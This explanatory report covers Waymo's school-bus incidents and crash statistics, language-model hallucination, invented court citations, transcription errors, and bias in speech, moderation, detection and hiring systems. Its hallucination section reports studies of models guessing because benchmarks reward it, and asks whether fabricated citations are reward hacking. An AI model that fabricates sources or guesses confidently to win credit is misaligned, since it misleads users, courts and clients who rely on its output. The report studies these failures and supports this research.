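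The Austin school district counted more incidents, documenting 19 by late November, and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company in an email whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

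In one of the January incidents, a Waymo coming towards the bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, but a single wrong answer from a remote worker in Michigan led it to drive past. Four human drivers had already passed the bus when the worker replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo. NTSB has not yet established why the worker answered "No". Because that answer put children at risk, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed the car briefly, there is a good case for requiring stronger confirmation before a car moves than before it stays put.

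On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the statement from news reports.

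Both statements could be true, because the later incidents may have happened mostly between November and March. Not every incident leads to a citation, since someone has to record the violation and then issue a ticket. The months since March also include the summer holidays. The claims are hard to compare because NHTSA's total is confidential. Austin's count rose by only five between late November and mid-January, so the agency's majority presumably includes incidents that happened elsewhere or later, or that the district counted differently.

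The November fix may have worked as intended despite the later incidents. It changed which of two rules ranked higher, but it could not stop a remote worker from giving a wrong answer, and the cars may have had other faults around school buses. NHTSA is examining both whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The question of cause may prove more useful.

### How do the crash rates compare with human drivers?

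These cases come from investigations of failures, so they can't show whether self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Human drivers fail too, and in the Austin incident they drove five of the six vehicles that passed the bus. A fair comparison needs crashes per mile driven, both for the automated fleet and for people driving on similar roads.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. In December 2025 it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The company has an interest in reporting low crash rates, but if the true reduction is anywhere near these figures, replacing human drivers with its cars on the same streets would prevent many more injuries than the faults described here have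 caused.

Whether a self-driving fleet appears safer than human drivers depends on which human driving it is compared with. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so comparing a fleet that stays in cities with all human driving would make the fleet look worse than it is. A fleet that stays off the road in floods or storms avoids some of the conditions in which people crash most, which makes it look better. The comparison also depends on how crashes are counted, because drivers leave many minor crashes unreported to the police, while American rules require companies to report theirs.

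An average can also hide a serious weakness in one situation. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles in all conditions. An automated fleet has 0.15 on 99% of its miles, but five on the remaining 1%, perhaps because it handles one kind of junction badly. Its overall rate is:

0.99 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 0.20

That is indeed 80% better than the human rate, but people who live beside one of those junctions face five times the usual risk.

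Crash rates leave out near misses. Waymo reported no collisions from either the school bus fault or the freeway incursions, so both could have continued for months without changing its crash rate. Uber's crash record before Tempe also gave no sign of how its software handled a person crossing mid-block. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. The test car had been the striking vehicle only twice, once when it hit a bent post beside a bicycle lane and once when its operator swerved to avoid an oncoming car.

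Software updates also make long-run rates harder to interpret, because these rates mix many versions of the system. The August 2025 release put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars within weeks, whereas human drivers don't all change their habits overnight. Most of the miles behind any long-run average came from earlier software. For an automated fleet, the rate since the last major release is more relevant, but it is less certain because it rests on fewer miles.

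The uncertainty is greatest for deaths, because they are rare. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. Americans have recently had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. In principle, it would have to do this again after every update that substantially changed how the cars drive.

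Waymo's figures also can't be applied to Tesla's FSD. A crash rate for FSD measures the software together with a driver who is supposed to correct it, and drivers may prevent many crashes the software alone would have caused. A low rate therefore wouldn't justify removing the driver or telling the driver to pay less attention.

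## Why do language systems state falsehoods, and what has that cost?

A false sentence from a language model usually looks just like a true one, so a reader has to look up the facts to tell them apart. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for fluent text that is false or has no basis in its sources. The consequences of hallucinations are easiest to trace in court records, because judges write down what a lawyer filed, why it was wrong and what happened next.

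### Why a false sentence reads like a true one

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. To continue the sentence "She was born on 12", it must choose a month. If its training text gave the woman's birthday many times, one month gets nearly all the probability. If the text never gave it, the probability spreads over all twelve months and the model picks one anyway. The sentence is equally grammatical and definite in both cases, and the reader cannot see the probabilities.

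Legal citations are especially easy for language models to invent. An American case citation consists of two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series, a page number and a year, in a fixed format. That format appears constantly in training data, so models learn it well. But no pattern connects a case's name with its volume and page, so a model can only memorise them. A model that has learned the format but not the numbers will write a false citation that looks normal.

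### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of why language models state falsehoods and why the problem persists. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It compares writing statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the simpler task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and its two error rates obey this inequality:

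rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid responses and *E* the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, *E* is 364 and *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know"), so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in its source, and pretraining pushes it towards zero. If a model can't tell real birthdays from random dates, it gets about half of the judgements wrong. The inequality then implies that nearly all the birthdays it states are false.

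Suppose the training text states 10,000 birthdays, and 2,000 of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that imitates its source will state birthdays for such people about that often, and it can only guess them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore expect a pretrained model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays in such a case, in an updated version of the argument titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The model should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear often in the training text.

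This result explains invented citations less well than invented birthdays. Authors and publishers mention the same work in many places, so few references should appear only once, yet language models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different cause: a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't establish it.

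### Why tests reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many false statements. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that some remain because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

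Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.75. A model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% likely gains 0.6. In general, if an error costs *L* points, answering pays only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A cost of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a cost of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

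The 2026 paper tested how scoring affects a simple safeguard. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions. With the safeguard on, a model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply these percentages:

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Right, safeguard | Wrong, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
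| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard cut Gemini's wrong answers by two-thirds, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would show a ten-point drop. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

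### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that language models state falsehoods because of how they are designed, and that better scoring cannot fix this. In their view, a model only continues patterns of words and cannot detect when it lacks a fact, so something outside the model has to check its claims and block the ones that fail. They report that such a checker prevented every false answer in their experiments.

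An outside checker is a good idea where a reliable database exists, but the claim about what models can't do is too strong. "I don't know" is also a string of words that a model can learn to produce in the right places. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors than the older o4-mini, which answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. However, o4-mini still got slightly more answers right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right.

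The same review cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid this by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be true, because a system that avoids every error by declining most questions would not be very useful.

The theory's definition of falsehood is also a problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework on which Kalai and colleagues built has no independent notion of truth and treats whatever the source of the training text contains as fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination. Real training text also contains many falsehoods, which a model can repeat without guessing.

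One study has directly tested the incentive half of the argument, with a mixed result. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from before and after the later stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before those stages to 56.7% after them. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had less effect.

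This is what one would expect if training rewards answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting any data, that the rise would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. The trained models may just have been following the instruction to supply citations. Settling this would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect, which this study did not do.

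Benchmarks are not solely to blame. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company that trains its own models can penalise wrong guesses even if public leaderboards do not.

### How often do current models guess wrongly?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test that does penalise guessing. Models answer hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without web search. They gain a point for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer, with no change for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported that the best models of November 2025 scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100.

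A year later, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2, which answers 79% of the questions correctly. The real improvement is probably larger, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The difference between 79 and 67 implies that Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and declines, or only partly answers, the remaining 9%. So it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, and it varies widely between models. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. The Decoder reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on the earlier version of the test.

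A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. A buyer needs to know both the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones. Neither figure measures how often a model errs in everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard and many products let the model search.

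### Invented cases in court

In 2023 two New York lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim, and one of them used ChatGPT for the research because the firm's legal database covered little federal law. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the cases, the two stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's summary of *Mata v. Avianca* in the public database *AI Hallucination Cases*.

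Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them more for defending the invented opinions after others had questioned them than for the original mistake.

The case became famous, and the software developer Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the story would stop other professionals from making the same mistake. It did not. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has been collecting such decisions, and his total has grown quickly:

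| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from Willison, the second from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and the last from Vaquill, a legal software company, which also reports that 1,492 of the decisions were American. The database grew by about 2.7 decisions a day in the second half of 2025, then by about five a day in both of the 2026 periods. These rates depend partly on how quickly Charlotin finds each decision.

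Charlotin counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on invented material. The material is usually a fake citation, but can also be a false quotation or a misdescribed case. With a few exceptions, he leaves out mere allegations. His count also omits fakes that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge ruled on them.

Most of the filers had no lawyer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers, up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove that small firms are more careless per filing, because she didn't know how many AI-assisted filings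 each kind of firm made. The tool was named in only 34 of the cases, half of which involved ChatGPT.

Government lawyers have made the same mistake. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer during an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in Britain by October 2026.

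These totals don't show how often the models are wrong, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. If ten times as many people use it and its error rate halves, the number of bad filings still rises fivefold. Use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also know what to look for now, so they probably catch a larger share of the fakes.

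The penalties have become heavier in some courts. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. People without lawyers can lose more than money. In Maine, in the same month as the *Mata* ruling, a court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal fees. Opponents and judges also lose hours searching for cases that were never there. (Why trained professionals file such material unchecked is a question about people as much as about models, and a later section takes it up.)

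Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, since a free online search will show that a case doesn't exist. False descriptions of real cases are harder to catch. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models wrote briefs that relied on overturned decisions or made unnecessary concessions. Only someone who knows the law and the client is likely to notice such mistakes.

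### Why looking things up leaves errors

The obvious remedy is to let the model look up facts, a method called retrieval. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, much as face recognition software does with a photograph. It does the same with the user's question, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model is then supposed to base its answer on these passages.

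Searching for sources before answering can fail when the search returns the wrong passage. A search that matches similar wording may return a decision from another state or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model can also misread the right passage, for example by reporting a losing party's argument as the court's conclusion. If the search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model reads it correctly 95% of the time, only about 86% of answers rest on a correct reading of the right source. The outcome in the other 14% depends on whether the model guesses or declines to answer, and Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring rewards guessing after a failed search just as it does when there is no search.

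In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools for hallucinations. They wrote just over 200 legal questions and fixed the set before testing. Some were ordinary research questions, some asked about a particular place or date, and some contained a false premise to see whether the tool would correct it. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support its claims.

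The study compared three legal tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4 working without retrieval. The legal tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites, and GPT-4 on about 43%. Retrieval helped, but some of the companies had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations or of invented citations, and the test contradicted the claim that they were free of hallucinations. Pfefferkorn's court cases include six that involved Westlaw's tools and three Lexis's.

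The range comes from testing 2024 products on hard questions. Naboulsi was still quoting it in November 2026, which suggests nobody has published a repeat of the test on current versions. Today's models are much better at reading documents, so the rate has probably fallen, but a law firm can't tell from this study by how much.

### Chatbots, transcripts and news answers

Companies have also been held responsible for what their systems tell customers. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt relied on the reply, and Air Canada refused the claim.

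In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, and that the correct policy was on the page the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is a strong precedent on who pays for false output, but it is weak evidence about why language models hallucinate, because it doesn't explain how the chatbot worked and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release.

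Speech recognition systems built like language models can also hallucinate. OpenAI's Whisper turns audio into text by predicting likely words, and it may keep predicting them when the speaker pauses. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through it and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, such as references to violence or made-up personal details. In one, Whisper turned a speaker's remark about a boy and an umbrella into an account of a killing.

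False text in one transcript in a hundred is a low rate for subtitles but a worrying one for medical notes. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a transcription tool built on Whisper, and that the tool deleted the original audio. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the notes could not have checked it against the recording. The 1% figure is not an estimate for ordinary consultations with current software, because Koenecke's team ran Whisper in 2023 on archived recordings, and many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that makes people pause more.

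Answers to news questions have far more faults, partly because reviewers count more kinds of fault. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, which Voronoi, a data graphics site, summarises less exactly as news content misrepresented in 45% of cases. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a missing or misleading reference, which affected 31% of answers. Serious inaccuracies, including invented details and out-of-date facts, affected 20%.

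The 20% figure is closer to a measure of hallucination, though it also includes answers that were true until the news changed. A model that names last year's office-holder may be accurately repeating its training text, and needs a more recent source. A missing reference is a different problem because the reader can't quickly check the answer, even when it is right.

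## Why do language and speech systems work worse for some groups?

In speech and text systems, as in face recognition, an average error rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Researchers have traced these differences to four main causes: too little training data from a group, labels that reflect the annotators' own judgements, proxies that measure the wrong thing, and associations that a model learns from ordinary text. The best-known studies date from 2019 to 2024 and tested systems that developers have since replaced. Later tests, where they exist, show fewer errors overall but not always smaller gaps between groups.

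### Too few recordings of some speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, compared how five commercial systems transcribed interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The systems came from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The researchers used 2,141 clips from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched them by length and by the speaker's age and gender. For each clip they calculated the word error rate:

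word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the software replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number the person said. The average error rate was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Even Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had rates of 0.27 and 0.15. If a transcript with an error rate above 0.5 is useless, the software failed on 23% of the clips of black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

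Speech systems of that period combined an acoustic model, which interpreted the sounds, with a language model, which estimated what sequences of words were likely. To find out which was at fault, the researchers compared error rates on 206 short phrases that black and white speakers had said in identical words. The rates were still about twice as high for the black speakers, so differences in vocabulary and grammar couldn't explain the gap. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models had probably been trained on too few recordings of black speakers. This is an inference, because they studied the systems' output and not the training recordings.

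Dialect seems to have mattered more than race. The black speakers from Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to that of the white speakers. The speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, used many more of these features, and their median error rate was 0.38. All the white speakers lived in California and all the black speakers lived in the East, so regional accents may account for part of the gap.

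Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The gap had shrunk from 16 percentage points in 2020 to about six, but the error rate for black speakers had gone from less than twice the rate for white speakers to three times as high. This comparison is rough because the 2020 clips were of conversation, which is harder to transcribe. A company could truthfully use these figures to report either progress or decline, so Ginjala and colleagues recommend publishing each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

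Whisper-large-v3 nearly closed the gap between black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.3% for black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. But it did worse on Indian accents than a Whisper model one-sixth its size, mainly because it added words nobody had said. For example, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

A newer system can be much worse for some accents than an older one. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. In each collection, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points, and it narrowed reliably over time in only two collections. For speakers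 of Nkore, a Ugandan language, one 2023 system from Meta had an error rate up to 65 points higher than that of an earlier version of Whisper.

Developers could easily have missed this, because only 12 of the 61 English speech tests described in their technical reports accounted for varied accents. However, the 16 systems came from rival organisations, so the results don't rule out steady improvement in any one company's product.

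*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) gives some further support to the view that training data matters more than size. It tested five small or older open systems on conversational African American English. The smallest system, which had learned from a much larger and more varied set of recordings, had the lowest error rate, 28.5%. The other four had rates between 42% and 56%.

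The errors can discourage people from using the technology. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that failures left African American users feeling like outsiders. The errors matter more when an employer uses software to score recorded interviews or a court relies on an automatic transcript, two uses that Koenecke and colleagues warned about.

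### Labels that carry the annotators' judgements

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined hate-speech classifiers whose problem lay in how their training data was labelled, so more data would not have fixed them. Developers had trained such classifiers on tweets that paid workers had labelled as offensive, abusive or harmless, usually without knowing who wrote them. Some words that sound rude to outsiders are ordinary in African American English. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

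Sap and colleagues took two widely used collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to carry a label of "offensive" or "abusive". The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives:

| Training collection | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
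|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates may understate the problem, because the researchers had to treat the workers' labels as correct. If a worker marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the classifier did the same, the test counted the classifier as correct. Reporting errors separately for each group therefore can't reveal a bias that the model shares with the labels.

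An experiment on the labelling itself avoids this problem. Workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some workers were first told the tweet's likely dialect or the author's likely race. Without that information, workers said in 42.5% of cases that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the likely dialect and to 30.1% when they were told the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the labels depended on more than the text, but not which set of labels is right, because some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of the workers were white.

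Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found similar bias in classifiers trained on five datasets, including one that Davidson and Weber had helped to build (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019). All of these were small research classifiers, so their error rates can't be applied to the systems that social networks use now.

### Plain writing mistaken for machine writing

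Detectors of AI-written text can't observe who wrote an essay, so they use a stand-in. A common one is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word. If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. But so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary, including many who are still learning English.

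Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on essays written by people. The detectors classified essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds almost perfectly but flagged as AI-generated more than half of the essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), reports an average false positive rate of 61% on the TOEFL essays, from a sample of 91 TOEFL and 88 American essays. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91.

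The two sets of essays differed in other ways, such as the writers' ages and the tasks, so the team also changed the word choice in the same essays. When ChatGPT rewrote the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When it simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more. A student could therefore reduce the risk of a false accusation by using ChatGPT, even though the detectors were meant to identify its output.

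Detectors don't have to fail this way. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the disputed British voice checks, trained detectors on essays from a graduate admissions test and found no bias against non-native speakers. They had the advantage of a large collection of essays by native and non-native speakers on the same tasks. A teacher who pastes homework into a general detector can't assume it is unbiased, and should ask the supplier for the detector's false positive rate among students like their own.

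### Prejudice absorbed from text

A model can also learn prejudice from unlabelled training text, because the text contains the opinions and habits of the people who wrote it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted a method that linguists had long used on people. They gave language models statements in African American English or standard American English, often with the same meaning, and asked what the speaker was like. The prompts never mentioned race.

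Five language models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others.

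When Hofmann's team asked directly about black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable answers. Training on human feedback had improved what the models wrote about race but had not removed their prejudiced response to dialect, so a test with questions only about named groups would have missed it. Courts don't decide cases this way, and the experiment doesn't show that the prejudice affected a real person.

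In 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found that language models also associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it was written in the dialect, the reverse of what Hofmann's study would suggest. How overt a model's bias is may therefore depend on which groups its developers had in mind during later training.

### Hiring: from Amazon's tool to name-swap audits

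Several of these causes can affect the same hiring tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had begun building software in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had realised that the software was marking women down for technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges.

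Amazon's engineers made the software ignore those terms, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't use others the same way, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters based its account on five people who knew the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of how a model can infer gender from a résumé, but nobody has shown that a woman was denied a job because of the tool.

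Researchers can test for discrimination more directly by changing only the name on a résumé. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more replies than those with typically black names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the difference.

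The same test on language models has given contradictory results:

| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan, 2024 | Three models measured how well résumés matched job descriptions | White-associated names favoured in 85% of tests, black-associated names in 9% |
| An and colleagues, 2025 | Five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés | Women scored higher than men; black men scored lower than white men |
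| Rozado, 2025 | 22 models chose between a man and a woman | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Karvonen and Marks, 2025 | Models decided whom to interview, given realistic details about the employer | Black and female candidates favoured, by up to 12 percentage points |

Differences in the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used models that convert text into lists of numbers and compared those lists, while the other teams asked chat models for a judgement. Developers train chat models further to avoid offensive answers, which may have led some of them to favour groups that older models disfavoured, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

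Small changes to the task can also change the result. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that showed little bias with a simple prompt showed more when the prompt included a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective. In David Rozado's test, the models chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the résumés had a larger effect than the gender of the names. An employer can't infer from any of these studies whether its own tool favours a group, or which one. It would have to test its own model with its own prompt and vacancies.

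Name-swap tests also miss bias triggered by anything other than a name. Amazon's tool, for example, picked up gender from a club and a college. A model could pass a name-swap test and still mark down gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill or raised children.

### What has Mobley v. Workday established?

The most important American lawsuit over hiring software has not yet produced a finding on whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, in 2023. He alleges that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. Four other plaintiffs over 40 say they had similar experiences with hundreds of applications.

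One tool in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Mobley has to show a significant difference in outcomes for a protected group, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the difference, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

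That order's only effect was to let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. At this stage, Judge Rita Lin considered only whether the allegations were plausible and whether the applicants' claims had enough in common. She did not find that there had been discrimination, though news of the order could easily give that impression.

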